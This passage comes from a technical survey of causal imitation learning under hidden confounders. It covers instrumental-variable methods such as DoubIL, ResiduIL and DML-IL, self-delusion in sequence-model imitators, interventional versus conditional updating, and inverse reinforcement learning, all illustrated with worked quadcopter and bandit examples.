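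( E[x_t − π(s_t) | s_(t−1)] )²,

which is zero when the policy's errors cancel out at every value of the previous state.

### DoubIL and ResiduIL

Swamy and colleagues offer two algorithms for this minimisation. DoubIL uses a simulator of the environment and applies imitation learning twice:

1. It fits an ordinary clone to the log. The clone is biased, but it reproduces how the expert and the noise together behaved in each state.
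2. For each recorded s_(t−1), it draws an action from the clone and lets the simulator produce a fresh s_t. The fresh state contains new noise instead of the gust that also altered the recorded x_t.
3. It fits a second policy that predicts the recorded x_t from the fresh states.

In the third step, the printed pseudocode fits the policy to individual pairs of a fresh state and a recorded action. In the quadcopter example this gives a slope of about −0.28, hardly better than the clone's. Each fresh state differs randomly from the average state that follows s_(t−1), and this random error in the input pulls the regression slope towards zero. Averaging the policy's output over several fresh states before squaring the error brings the slope back to −0.5. The appendix shows that the experiments did this with four or eight samples.

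ResiduIL needs only the log. It solves the restriction through the same kind of contest as Liao and colleagues' estimator, here between the policy and a function f of the previous state:

min over π, max over f of E[ 2(x_t − π(s_t)) · f(s_(t−1)) − f(s_(t−1))² ].

In the quadcopter example with π(s) = θs and f(s) = ωs, maximising over ω gives 2.25(θ + 0.5)², which is smallest at θ = −0.5.

Over T steps, with rewards between −1 and 1, the shortfall from the expert's return is at most

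c · κ · ε · T².

Here ε is the square root of the minimised quantity. The constant c limits how much a small change in the intended action can alter the distribution of the noisy action; it is 1/2 for standard normal noise. The factor κ grows as the instrument weakens. In a one-dimensional linear Gaussian problem, κ is 1 divided by the correlation between the instrument and the current state, so the quadcopter example has κ = 4/3. The bound assumes that the imitator faces the same kind of noise as the expert.

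Swamy and colleagues tested both algorithms on a simulated lunar lander and on two simulated walking robots, HalfCheetah and Ant. At each step, they added Gaussian noise to a trained expert's actions, combining a new draw with the draw from the previous step. Both algorithms matched the expert's intended actions more closely than cloning did, and with enough data they nearly matched the expert's performance on the walking tasks. The noise had exactly the structure the method assumes, so these results provide little evidence of how the algorithms would perform in real wind.

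Comparing the two policies also tests for confounding. In each state, the clone's action minus the instrumental policy's action equals the average noise. In the quadcopter example the difference is 0.25s, so when the craft is four units to the left, the wind is on average still pushing it left by one unit. An invalid instrument makes the test unreliable because the instrumental policy is then wrong.

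### Separating the expert's private knowledge from noise

An earlier workshop paper, *What Would the Expert do(·)?* by Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, proposed using past states as instruments to handle both persistent disturbances and experts who respond to something the learner cannot see. Private knowledge is harder to handle. If an airline's pricing expert raises margins throughout a busy season, the season affects both last week's bookings and today's margin, so the past state is no longer independent of the hidden influences on the action.

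Shao and colleagues therefore treat private knowledge and noise separately. At step t, the recorded action x_t is πE(s_t, o_t) + e_t, with o_t for the expert's private knowledge and e_t for the noise. Both may change over time and may directly affect the next state, but only o_t enters the reward. The imitator's target is the expert's average decision given the recorded history h_t, which contains all states up to s_t and all actions before x_t:

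πh(h_t) = E[ πE(s_t, o_t) | h_t ].

The key assumption is a noise horizon k such that e_t is independent of e_(t−k). The argument requires e_t to be independent of all noise up to step t − k. This condition is slightly stronger, because noise with a weekly rhythm could be independent at a lag of three days but dependent again at a lag of seven.

Averaging the recorded action over everything that can follow the old history h_(t−k) gives

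E[x_t | h_(t−k)] = E[πh(h_t) | h_(t−k)] + E[e_t | h_(t−k)],

and the last term is zero. The old history may still carry information about o_t, but this does no harm, because πh is meant to use that information. The imitator therefore looks for a policy that satisfies

E[ x_t − πh(h_t) | h_(t−k) ] = 0.

In Shao's thesis, the noise model of Swamy and colleagues is the special case with k = 2 and no private knowledge. The rule then gives s_(t−2) as the instrument, although s_(t−1) is also valid in the quadcopter example. Going back the extra step matters when noise affects the state and the action at the same time. For example, in the ticket-pricing simulation of Shao and colleagues, a rise in operating costs immediately raises the price and lowers the recorded profit.

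Policies other than πh can also satisfy the restriction. Because h_(t−k) is part of h_t, a policy can ignore everything more recent and output E[x_t | h_(t−k)], which satisfies the restriction exactly. In the quadcopter example with s_(t−1) as the instrument, an autopilot that moves by −0.375 s_(t−1) satisfies it as well as the true rule does. DoubIL and ResiduIL avoid this problem by allowing only policies based on the current state. A policy that uses the history needs a similar limit, such as excluding the oldest records from its inputs and using them only as instruments, provided that they still help predict the remaining inputs.

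### The steps of DML-IL

The algorithm of Shao and colleagues, DML-IL, resembles DoubIL but learns its own generator instead of relying on a simulator:

1. It trains a roll-out model on the log. Given an old history h_(t−k), the model generates the following k steps and the action x_t.
2. It takes old histories from the log and uses the model to complete them.
3. It trains a neural network, the policy, to predict the generated action from the generated history.

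As with DoubIL, the last step works only with averages. A perfect roll-out model would generate pairs of histories and actions with the same correlation as the recorded pairs, so a policy fitted to individual pairs would be the confounded clone. The restriction requires the policy's average output over many roll-outs from the same old history to match the average action.

DML stands for double machine learning, a technique that keeps errors in a first estimate from distorting a second one. A version of the algorithm splits the trajectories into groups and completes the histories in each group with a model trained on the other groups. The error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N for N samples under regularity conditions, including a valid instrument and a sufficiently accurate roll-out model.

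Shao and colleagues bound the gap between the expert's return and the imitator's by

T² · (c · ε · ν + 2δ).

The term δ measures how much of the expert's private knowledge cannot be inferred from the history, and more data does not reduce it. The constant c has the same meaning as before, ε is the policy's remaining error in the moment restriction, and ν corresponds to κ. Shao and colleagues prove that ν never falls as k rises. When δ = 0, the formula becomes the bound for DoubIL and ResiduIL.

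The bound has a flaw when δ is not zero. The constant ν is the largest ratio, among admissible policies, of a policy's distance from πE to its error in the moment restriction. The target πh has no error in the restriction but still differs from πE whenever the history leaves o_t uncertain, so the ratio is infinite and the bound is vacuous. Measuring distance from πh instead would fix this, but policies that ignore recent history would still have to be excluded.

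### Results on simulated robots

Shao and colleagues tested DML-IL on three walking robots, Ant, Half Cheetah and Hopper, in the physics simulator MuJoCo. Each robot had to keep to a target speed that varied during the episode. The expert saw the target, but the log did not include it. Noise affected states and actions for 1 to 20 steps. The imitators learned from 40 trajectories of 500 steps each. A score of 1 stands for the expert without noise and 0 for a random policy.

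DML-IL scored higher than every other method on all three robots. ResiduIL removed the noise but could not infer the target speed. Behavioral cloning learned no meaningful policy, whether or not it used the history. Other algorithms for solving the same moment restriction did poorly on the Ant robot, so success also depends on the solver.

Two features of the set-up limit what these results establish. First, the experimenters divided the robot's recorded movement by the target speed so that the target could be inferred from the history, which may not be possible with an ordinary log. Second, the policy network's input included the three old states used as the instrument, along with the k later states. The moment restriction therefore does not rule out a policy that uses only the three old states, so the theory does not explain why the network learned a better one.

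### When the assumed noise length is wrong

Suppose that each gust in the quadcopter example affects three consecutive movements instead of two. The pilot still intends −0.5 s_t.

| Instrument | Estimated rule | Correlation with the current position |
|---|---|---|
| None (cloning) | −0.16 | – |
| s_(t−1) | −0.34 | 0.84 |
| s_(t−2) | −0.50 | 0.56 |
| s_(t−3) | −0.50 | 0.28 |
| s_(t−6) | −0.50 | 0.03 |

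An instrument that is too recent removes only part of the bias, however much data is used. One that is older than necessary still gives a consistent estimate, but it is weak. The correlation halves with each step beyond s_(t−2), so matching the precision of s_(t−2) with s_(t−6) takes about 256 times as many records. An upper bound on k is therefore enough for validity, as Shao and colleagues note, but a bound far above k can make the estimate too imprecise to be useful.

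They also measured what happens when the assumed horizon is too short. The true horizon was 10, and the noise at each step was the average of ten random draws, with one draw replaced at every step. This determines the correlation between the current noise and the noise at the assumed horizon.

| Assumed horizon | Remaining noise correlation | Half Cheetah score | Ticket-pricing score |
|---|---|---|---|
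| 10 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| 6 | 0.4 | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

On Half Cheetah, the policy holds up at an assumed horizon of 6 but loses half of its score at 5. The standard deviations there are between 0.12 and 0.31, so the exact horizon at which the score drops is uncertain. On ticket pricing, the score falls as soon as the assumed horizon is shortened. Both policies are nearly worthless at an assumed horizon of 1. Nobody could have predicted from the log on which task the error would do less harm.

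### Choosing the instrument from the data

Zeng, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables*, try to find the noise length from the log itself. In their C2L model, short for confounded causal imitation learning, a disturbance affects the action at its own step and at the next τ steps. The most recent valid instrument is then s_(t−τ), and the imitator does not know τ. (By these equations the model of Swamy and colleagues has τ = 1, although the paper gives 2.)

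Their test constructs a pseudo-variable for each candidate state s_j. It first solves the moment restriction as if s_j were valid, which gives a function l, and then computes the residual

R = x_t − l(s_t).

By construction, R averages to zero at every value of s_j. If s_j is a valid instrument, l is the expert's policy and R is pure noise, so it is independent of s_j. Otherwise, l is wrong and R still contains part of the state, so its spread or shape may vary with s_j even though its average does not. The algorithm starts with s_(t−1), applies a general test of independence, and moves one step back after each rejection until a candidate passes.

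A valid instrument always passes in a large enough sample, but an invalid one may pass too. Zeng and colleagues prove that if all relationships are linear and all noise is Gaussian, every candidate passes. In the example with three-step gusts, if s_(t−1) is the candidate, R = x_t + 0.34 s_t has zero covariance with it. Jointly Gaussian variables with zero covariance are independent, so the test would accept an instrument that gives −0.34 instead of −0.50. In linear models, the test becomes conclusive if some of the noise that moves the states is non-Gaussian.

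For nonlinear models, Zeng and colleagues assume that a certain mixed derivative of the log joint density of R and s_j is non-zero whenever l differs from the expert's policy. If R and s_j were independent, their log joint density would be a sum of two separate terms, and this derivative would be zero. So the assumption already implies that a wrong l always leaves a detectable dependence between R and s_j, which the theorem was supposed to prove. The assumption may well hold in practice, but it can't be confirmed from the recorded demonstrations.

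The test also does not check the exclusion condition, because no old state affects the action directly in the C2L model. In a small sample, the test may pass only because there are too few data to reveal the dependence.

In experiments on LunarLander, HalfCheetah and AntBulletEnv, Zeng and colleagues varied the number of trajectories from 10 to 50 and the duration of the noise from 3 to 7 steps, and they tested seven families of noise distributions. With enough trajectories, the test picked the valid instrument in more than 80% of cases in every setting, and in about 90% on HalfCheetah and AntBulletEnv. Results on LunarLander were somewhat more sensitive to non-Gaussian noise.

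They then trained policies with the chosen instrument, using extensions of DoubIL and ResiduIL. Both extensions did better than cloning and the original algorithms. By default the noise lasted three steps, which makes s_(t−1), the instrument the original algorithms use, invalid. The comparison therefore confirms that using a valid instrument matters, but it does not show that the extensions have an advantage when noise is brief.

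Another weakness of their simulator version is that it gets from s_(t−2) to s_t by applying the clone twice with independent noise, although the real noise persisted from one step to the next. With the three-step gusts, this gives −0.39 even if the policy's output is averaged correctly. The offline version uses only recorded states and gives −0.50.

### What the methods leave unknown about the dynamics

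None of these algorithms returns the interventional transition P(s' | s, do(x)). DoubIL is given a simulator, and ResiduIL does not predict next states. DML-IL's roll-out model predicts the states that tended to follow an earlier history under the expert's control and noise, but not those that would follow if the imitator chose a different action.

How much this matters depends on where the noise enters. In the quadcopter example, wind changes the next position only through the recorded movement. Someone who needs the dynamics can therefore estimate them by counting recorded transitions, because causal consistency holds for the dynamics even though it fails for the policy. In the model of Shao and colleagues, the private knowledge and the noise can both affect the next state directly. When they do, the recorded transitions are confounded, and recovering the policy does not remove the confounding.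 An imitator with a new goal would also need one of the methods for learning dynamics.

### When an old state affects the action directly

The exclusion condition fails if the expert responds to past states. Suppose the pilot reacts slowly and moves by −0.25 s_(t−1), with gusts that again last for two movements. An analyst who assumes that only the current position matters gets −0.29 with s_(t−1) as the instrument, −0.35 with s_(t−2) and −0.38 with s_(t−3). All three estimates are wrong because the pilot doesn't respond to s_t at all.

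The disagreement is a sign that some instruments may be invalid, because valid ones would all give the same answer in a large sample. Shao and colleagues suggest checking for such disagreement with overidentification tests, and also testing whether the instrument is independent of the residual. An analyst who suspects a delay can include s_(t−1) as an input to the policy and use older positions as the instruments.

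An incomplete state has a similar effect. If the log contains position but not speed, and the pilot reacts to speed, then an earlier position helps predict the action because the change in position reveals the speed. Swamy and colleagues removed the legs from their lunar lander because the leg joints have their own state, which the recorded observations omit.

Noise may also depend on the state, which violates independence. Assistance software, one of Swamy and colleagues' examples, presumably decides how to intervene based on what the user and the machine have been doing. Its corrections therefore depend on earlier states, however far back the imitator goes for an instrument.

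Some disturbances can last for a whole episode, such as a chronic illness during a hospital stay or a steady wind during a flight. Suppose a constant wind c, different on each flight, is added to the brief gusts. The craft settles around the distance 2c, where the pilot's correction of −0.5 × 2c cancels the wind. Old positions then predict the current position but not the movement, so the estimated rule approaches zero as the instrument gets older. Very old instruments would even give nearly the same estimate as each other, and the imitator would conclude that the pilot wasn't steering.

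## A hidden context that stays fixed through an episode

The instruments of the previous section fail when the wind is steady, because it is already blowing when the first position is logged. But a variable that stays fixed through an episode affects every step, so an imitator can gradually work out its value and may eventually act as well as an expert who knew it from the start. In *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference*, Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues (2022) describe drivers who have heard the weather forecast and slow down for ice they can't see on the road. A self-driving car may have no forecast, but it can learn about the ice from how it handles on the first few bends.

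In the usual model, the environment draws a context c from a distribution P(c) at the start of each episode and keeps it until the end. The next state follows P(s' | s, x, c), the reward is R(s, x, c), and the expert, who knows c, chooses action x with probability πE(x | s, c). The log contains states and actions from many episodes but not their contexts. Because c does not vary within an episode, confounding appears only when a learner pools episodes with different contexts.

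### Repeating a random first choice

Suppose a gambling machine has two arms, and a fair coin flip before each episode determines which one is better. The better arm pays out in 75% of pulls and the other in 25%. The expert knows which arm is better and always pulls it. The log contains every pull and payout. The clone is a sequence model that predicts the next pull from all earlier pulls and payouts.

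To predict the expert's next pull, the model must in effect estimate c from the history. On recorded episodes, the correct estimate is

P(c | history) ∝ P(c) · Π over t of πE(x_t | s_t, c) · P(s_(t+1) | s_t, x_t, c),

where ∝ means "proportional to" and Π stands for a product. The factor πE belongs there because the expert's pulls reveal what the expert knew. An imitator's own pulls reveal nothing about c, so once the imitator is acting, the correct estimate leaves that factor out:

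P(c | states, do(actions)) ∝ P(c) · Π over t of P(s_(t+1) | s_t, x_t, c).

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) derives both the first rule, conditional updating, and the second, interventional updating. Suppose the imitator picks arm 1 at random and gets no payout.

| Rule | Weight on "arm 1 is better" | Weight on "arm 2 is better" | Probability that arm 1 is better |
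|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.5 × 1 × 0.25 = 0.125 | 0.5 × 0 × 0.75 = 0 | 1 |
| Interventional | 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125 | 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375 | 0.25 |

Under the conditional rule, the clone infers which arm is better from the random pull alone, and no number of failures can change that inference, so it pulls arm 1 for the rest of the episode. Under the interventional rule, each payout on an arm triples the odds that it is the better one, and each failure divides them by three. An imitator that pulls each arm with the updated probability that it is better soon finds the better arm.

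| Rounds already played | Clone pulls the better arm | Interventional learner pulls the better arm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 63% |
| 5 | 50% | 84% |
| 10 | 50% | 93% |
| 20 | 50% | 99% |

Ortega and colleagues call the clone's error self-delusion. The error comes from the gap between observed and interventional transitions. On the first pull, P(payout | x = 1) is 0.75 in the log, but P(payout | do(x = 1)) is 0.50. A larger log would not help, because the clone already predicts the expert's pulls perfectly. The log lacks any episode in which somebody pulls the worse arm, sees it fail and switches.

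Ortega and colleagues extend the argument to language models, which learn from text by people who knew things that the text leaves out. A model's own words enter its input in the same form as a user's words, although only the user's words are evidence about the world. In an imagined conversation, a fast-food assistant tells a customer that cheeseburgers are on the menu. The customer corrects it, but it repeats the claim when asked again.

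### Noisy experts and noisy outcomes

If the expert sometimes errs, its actions are weaker evidence about the context, so self-delusion is less complete. In a five-armed version from Ortega and colleagues, the expert pulls the best arm with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. The payout probabilities are again 0.75 for the best arm and 0.25 for the rest, and each arm initially has a 0.2 probability of being the best. After one pull without a payout, the interventional rule lowers that arm's probability of being the best to 0.08. The conditional rule raises it to 0.33, because it also counts the pull as evidence, which multiplies the arm's odds by six, while the failure only divides them by three.

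In one of three sample runs with conditional updating, the imitator pulled arm 3 in 19 of 20 rounds and received five payouts, although arm 1 was the best arm. Another run settled on arm 2. All three runs with interventional updating settled on arm 1.

With two arms, we can calculate when a clone recovers from a wrong belief. Let p be the probability that the expert pulls the better arm, and let the better arm pay out with probability q and the other with probability 1 − q. A clone that is nearly certain the wrong arm is better pulls that arm with probability p. If it counts its own pulls as evidence, they move its log-odds towards the wrong arm by an average of (2p − 1) · log(p / (1 − p)) per round, while outcomes move them towards the right arm by an average of (2q − 1) · log(q / (1 − q)). The clone therefore recovers if q is greater than p, but may never recover if p is greater than q.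 With q = 0.75, a clone of an expert who is right 70% of the time eventually matches the expert, whereas a clone of one who is right 80% of the time may never do so.

In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) found such sharp thresholds in simulations with five arms and 2,000 rounds. A slight change in the noise could turn a conditional learner that matched the expert into one that repeated a random arm indefinitely. The interventional learner matched the expert at every noise level except one, where the feedback was equally likely to be right or wrong and the history therefore contained no information.

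### Training on the imitator's own histories

A clone trains off-policy, on histories the expert produced, whereas on-policy training uses histories the imitator produces. Ortega and colleagues describe an on-policy method called counterfactual teaching. The imitator acts, the expert reveals what they would have done at that point, and training raises the probability that the imitator gives to the expert's choice. The imitator's own action stays in the history. In the two-armed example, the expert names arm 2 in 75% of the training episodes in which the imitator has pulled arm 1 without a payout, so the model learns the interventional probability without computing it.

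Recorded demonstrations can't replace the expert here. If the imitator's first action differs from the recorded one, the rest of the recording no longer applies. Another recording that begins with the imitator's action may come from a different context.

DAgger, an older algorithm, also has the expert label states that the imitator reaches, though its purpose was to stop small errors from compounding. GAIL is also on-policy, but it doesn't need the expert to label these states.

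Swamy and colleagues give conditions under which on-policy training eventually matches the expert's average reward per step. A long enough history must reveal what matters about the context, some history-based policy must be able to match the expert in the long run, and early mistakes must be recoverable. For methods like DAgger, the long-run gap is at most εH, where ε is the matching error that remains late in the episode and H is the reward lost in recovering from one mistake. The bound for off-policy training adds up the errors from all steps, so early mistakes count even if the learner later stops making them.

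Their proof that off-policy training can be this bad uses a robot beside a cliff. The robot falls at step t with probability 1/(t + 1) and earns nothing afterwards. The error at each step shrinks to zero, yet the robot almost surely falls eventually. The proof sums these probabilities as if the robot could fall repeatedly, which gives an infinite gap even though rewards are bounded. The correct gap is the expert's whole reward, which still supports the warning. But the example has no hidden context, and on-policy training would not help an imitator whose first wrong guess is fatal.

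They also trained two simulated robots to run at a target speed that the expert knew. The clone performed worse on average when given the last five time steps than when given only the current state. DAgger's performance did not drop sharply with the longer history, and it eventually predicted the expert's actions better with the history than without it. DAgger also received expert labels for additional trajectories, which may explain part of its lead over the clone but can't explain why a longer history hurt the clone.

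*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) recommends first learning the structure of a task from recorded data, which takes the most data, and then removing the delusion with a smaller amount of online, on-policy training.

### Inferring the context without asking the expert

Vuorio and colleagues try to learn the interventional policy from stored demonstrations, without further help from the expert. They first prove that demonstrations alone are enough if there are infinitely many, each is infinitely long, and the expert tries every action in every state infinitely often. The learner can then treat each recorded episode i as a separate unconfounded dataset. It counts actions and transitions within the episode to get the transition probabilities P_i(s' | s, x) and the expert's policy π_i(x | s) for that episode's context. When the imitator acts, it weights each recorded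 episode by how well P_i predicts the transitions the imitator has seen so far, and follows the weighted average of the policies π_i.

An expert who always pulls the better arm fails the third condition, because no episode shows the other arm's payouts. If the expert pulls the worse arm 10% of the time, long episodes show payouts from both. Suppose the imitator pulls arm 1 and gets no payout. Episodes in which arm 2 was better then receive a total weight of 0.75, so the imitator pulls arm 2 next with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70.

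Real demonstrations are short and leave gaps, so the practical algorithm also lets the imitator explore the environment. It trains three neural networks: an inference model q(ĉ | history) that estimates the context, a dynamics model p(s' | s, x, ĉ) and a policy π(x | s, ĉ). The estimate ĉ is a list of numbers with no fixed meaning, and any code that helps to predict the transitions will do. The training loop repeats three steps:

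1. The environment draws a new context, and the imitator acts in it using the current policy and its current estimate ĉ.
2. The algorithm adjusts the inference and dynamics models to raise the average of log p(s_(t+1) | s_t, x_t, ĉ) − β · D, where D measures how far the estimate has moved since the previous step and β sets the penalty for moving.
3. The inference model labels the stored expert trajectories with estimated contexts, and the policy learns to clone the expert's actions given s and ĉ.

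The second step is a form of variational inference, which fits an approximate distribution over an unobserved quantity by optimisation. This step yields the interventional rule because the exploring imitator doesn't know c, so its actions contain no information about c beyond what the earlier history provides. The inference model can therefore learn about c only from transitions. On the expert's trajectories, the model infers c from what followed each action and doesn't use the expert's choice of action as evidence.

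The algorithm returns a policy and context-specific transition probabilities, but it does not recover a reward function. The transition probabilities are interventional because the data come from the imitator's own actions.

The third step works only if the transitions in the expert's recordings reveal the context c. Suppose arm 1 gives a reward 75% or 25% of the time, depending on c, while arm 2 gives one 50% of the time in both contexts. The expert pulls arm 1 when its rate is 75% and arm 2 otherwise. Recordings in which the expert pulls arm 2 then contain no information about c. If both contexts are equally common, labels drawn from the inferred probabilities will be wrong for about half of these recordings, so a third of the recordings labelled "arm 1 is better" will show the expert pulling arm 2. The resulting policy will pull arm 2 a third of the time even when the imitator has established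 that arm 1 is better.

Contexts with the same dynamics must also require the same behaviour, and the demonstrations must cover the states that the imitator will reach. Vuorio and colleagues offer a variant for when the imitator cannot explore. It learns a simulator of the dynamics from the demonstrations and trains the inference model on simulated episodes, but the simulator has no data on actions that the expert avoided.

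On the five-armed problem, an ordinary clone with memory behaved almost exactly like the conditional rule, and the new method behaved like the interventional one. Three harder tasks involved, in turn, a lunar lander whose left and right engine controls might be swapped, a robot with an unknown target speed, and a robot with an unknown destination. The method clearly beat the clone on all three. It matched DAgger on two and came close on the third, without querying the expert during training.

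GAIL beat the cloned policy only on the lander. It failed on the five-armed problem because a policy that always pulls one arm can maximise GAIL's learned reward, even though the expert pulls a mix of arms. So it is harder in practice than in theory to match the expert by on-policy training.

These results show that the method can work under favourable conditions. The experimenters generated unlimited expert data. They also added randomness to the environments, which made outcomes less informative than the expert's actions and so caused the delusion.

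### Experts who never had to look

Even a correct interventional policy may be slow to find the context, because the experts it imitates already knew the context. A driver who knows the route never stops to read a map, so an imitator that acts as this driver would, given its best guess about the route, doesn't read one either. Vuorio and colleagues acknowledge that their policy may not identify the context as fast as possible.

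Whoever collects the demonstrations can change this by hiding information from the expert. Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025), in *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, did so in two maze video games and in a task where a person steers a real robot to insert pegs into holes. The game players saw only their immediate surroundings, and the robot's operators could not see the shape of the hole, so they all had to explore. Policies cloned from these demonstrations, but trained on the full observations, succeeded more often on new mazes and shapes than clones of fully informed experts.

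Their theory bounds the shortfall from the best policy for each new task. One term in the bound grows with √(I/m), where I is the amount of task information available to the expert and m is the number of tasks demonstrated, so halving I reduces this term as much as doubling m does. Zisselman and colleagues studied generalisation, but blindfolding the expert can also prevent self-delusion. If the expert acts only on a history that the imitator can see too, πE does not depend on c and drops out of the conditional rule, which then equals the interventional one. However, a blindfolded expert is slower, and exploring may be unacceptable for some tasks, such as treating patients.

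### When the context distribution changes

The mix of contexts in the log may differ from the mix the imitator meets. For an imitator that infers the context from outcomes, this difference matters mainly at the start. If the odds based on the log are nine to one in favour of the wrong arm, the interventional learner needs two extra informative outcomes to cancel them, which takes about four more rounds on average.

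The problem is worse when the log contains no outcomes that reveal the context. *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (Tennenholtz, Hallak and colleagues, 2021) studies an imitator that sees the context when it acts but doesn't know which context each recorded episode came from. This can happen when a company adds a new feature to its user profiles after collecting the data. The imitator can explore the environment, so it knows the dynamics, but it sees no rewards.

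In their example, an agent can enter room B or room C. The reward is in room B in context 1 and in room C in context 2. The expert always enters the room with the reward. If both contexts are equally common, each room accounts for half of the log. A policy that always enters the room without the reward would produce the same log. The data therefore can't rule out that the rewards are swapped and that this policy is optimal.

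The ambiguity set is the set of deterministic policies whose occupancy measure, averaged over contexts, matches the log. Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that, when the distribution has not changed, the data cannot rule out any policy in this set, because each one is optimal under some reward function. Here the set has two members, and choosing one at random at the start of each episode earns half the expert's reward on average.

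If context 1 has a probability of 70% both in the log and in deployment, the expert enters room B in 70% of episodes and the reversed policy in only 30%, so the data identify the expert's policy. They no longer do if the log may have had a different mix of contexts. A log in which 70% of episodes enter room B fits the expert under a 70/30 mix and the reversed policy under a 30/70 mix equally well. Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that whenever the context does not affect the transitions and there are at least as many contexts as actions, there are two policies that fit the log equally well under different mixes, and one is optimal under a reward that makes the other the worst possible.

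They also state that if the reward doesn't depend on the context, every policy in the ambiguity set is optimal, even if the context distribution changes. This is true when the distribution stays the same but can fail when it changes, as a medical example shows. Treatment A cures all patients of types 1 and 3 and none of type 2. Treatment B cures half of types 2 and 3 and none of type 1. The log covers 25% type 1, 50% type 2 and 25% type 3, and the expert gives B only to type 2. Half of the recorded patients therefore receive A, and all of them recover. The other half receive B, and half of them recover. Suppose the imitator then treats only types 1 and 3, in equal numbers. Giving A to type 1 and B to type 3 reproduces the log exactly, so it cures 75% of patients, the same share the expert cured, although giving everybody A would cure them all.

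Their experiment with a changed distribution did not expose this problem. An agent had to reach a goal in a grid of rooms, and only the distribution of wall layouts changed. Performance was about the same with and without the change, as one would expect if the goal is similarly easy to reach in all layouts.

Limiting how much the context distribution can change between log and deployment helps if the limit is tight. If the odds of each context differ by at most a factor Γ, every entry of the expert policy's occupancy measure is within Γ − 1 of its value in the log. At Γ = 2 this allows a difference of 1, and since no entry can exceed 1, the condition is practically useless.

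Imitators that receive rewards during training can still use the logged demonstrations. Tennenholtz and colleagues reweight the recorded trajectories to bring the expert's occupancy measure close to the imitator's, then combine the reward with a penalty for departing from the reweighted measure. They weight whole trajectories because each has a single context.

In a simulated recommender system with 100 expert trajectories and no rewards, imitation was optimal when the distribution stayed the same but catastrophic when it was mirrored. In four simulated care tasks with rewards, such as feeding and dressing a patient, using the expert data led to better policies than reinforcement learning alone. The reweighting improved results further in several cases.

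### Contexts that change or leave no trace

A learner that assumes a fixed context adapts slowly if the context changes during the episode. After 20 rounds of the two-armed example, the interventional learner typically has odds of 3^10, or about 59,000 to 1, in favour of the better arm. If the arms then swap, it needs about 20 more rounds to return to even odds. Vuorio and colleagues point out that the context can change during a drive, since conditions can differ from one stretch of road to the next.

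The learner can correct for this by including the chance of a change in its update. If the arms swap with probability 0.05 before each round, the learner replaces its probability b for an arm with 0.95b + 0.05(1 − b) before every pull. The odds then never exceed 19 to 1 at the start of a round, and three contrary outcomes in a row are enough to put the other arm ahead. The update requires a rough estimate of how often changes occur. If the probability of a swap is 0.5, b returns to 0.5 before every pull, so past outcomes don't help the learner choose.

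Other information can compensate when the hidden variable changes. *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (2026) studies a hidden state that affects the expert's action one step later, where the log contains noisy measurements of that state. Shao and colleagues allow both noise and private knowledge that changes, under the restrictions described in the previous section.

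No update rule helps if the context never affects anything the imitator observes. Suppose the imitator cannot see the payouts from the two arms and the log does not record them. The interventional learner then stays at even odds and switches between the arms at random, while the clone repeats its first choice, and both pull the better arm half of the time. The same problem arises with any context that affects only an unrecorded reward, such as the target speeds in the robot experiments. The imitators could infer those speeds only because the experimenters supplied a signal, such as an indicator of whether the robot was running too fast or too slowly.

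## Inferring rewards when the diagram is known

A clone repeats the expert's mistakes. An imitator with some knowledge of which outcomes are good can try to correct those mistakes through inverse reinforcement learning. This requires predicting the outcomes of policies that the expert never followed, and a hidden confounder distorts such predictions. A causal diagram can show which policies' outcomes the imitator can predict correctly from the log.

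### Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning under confounding

Bareinboim and colleagues compare two versions of a car-following task. In both, x = 1 means the driver accelerates, y is the resulting distance to the car in front (coded 0 or 1), and the reward is αy. The imitator knows that α is positive but doesn't know its size.

In the unconfounded version, y = x, and an operating error stops the driver from accelerating 10% of the time. The driver earns 0.9α on average, and so does a clone. Inverse reinforcement learning instead looks for the policy with the smallest worst-case shortfall from the driver. A policy that accelerates with probability p falls short by α(0.9 − p), which is lowest at p = 1 whatever the value of α. The imitator therefore always accelerates and earns α, more than the driver. (Strictly, the scale of α has to be fixed first, because an adversary could otherwise shrink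 any advantage to almost nothing.)

The confounded version is a simpler form of the tail-light example. The car in front brakes half of the time (U = 1), and the driver accelerates only when it isn't braking, so x = ¬U. The outcome y = x ⊕ U is therefore always 1. In the drone footage, which again doesn't show the tail light, y = 1 whether or not the driver accelerates. Treating these frequencies as the effects of the imitator's own actions gives a predicted reward of α for every policy, which implies that the imitator can match the driver by always accelerating. Every policy available to the imitator actually earns 0.5α, so the error doesn't lead to a worse policy, but it does give a false guarantee of matching the driver.

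Confounding can also lead the method to a bad policy. In the two-action example, with a reward for reaching the good state, the method would always choose x = 1, like the planner that relied on the observed transitions.

### Ambiguous rewards and confounded outcomes

The ambiguity of rewards is a separate problem from confounding. In the unconfounded car example, the imitator can predict y perfectly for every policy, but the value of y depends on α, and the records are the same whatever α is. Bareinboim and colleagues state the general result that the diagram and the data never identify a policy's expected reward if the reward function is unknown. Only knowledge about the reward can resolve this ambiguity, but such knowledge does not correct for confounding. When the tail light was missing, knowing α exactly would not have helped the imitator, because its prediction of y was wrong.

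The imitator's knowledge of the reward also determines whether it can outdo the expert. Suppose that in the unconfounded example α could be either 1 or −1. The worst-case shortfall is then |0.9 − p|, which is lowest at p = 0.9, the driver's own frequency. For any family of reward functions that contains the negative of each of its members, the imitator can at best guarantee to match the expert, because a change that improves on the expert under one function does worse than the expert under its negative. To guarantee an improvement, the imitator needs one-sided knowledge, for instance that a larger distance is never worse.

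Confounding can also leave the reward for each action undetermined, which Ruan and colleagues address with bounds in *Causal Imitation for Markov Decision Processes*.

### Minimal imitation backdoor sets

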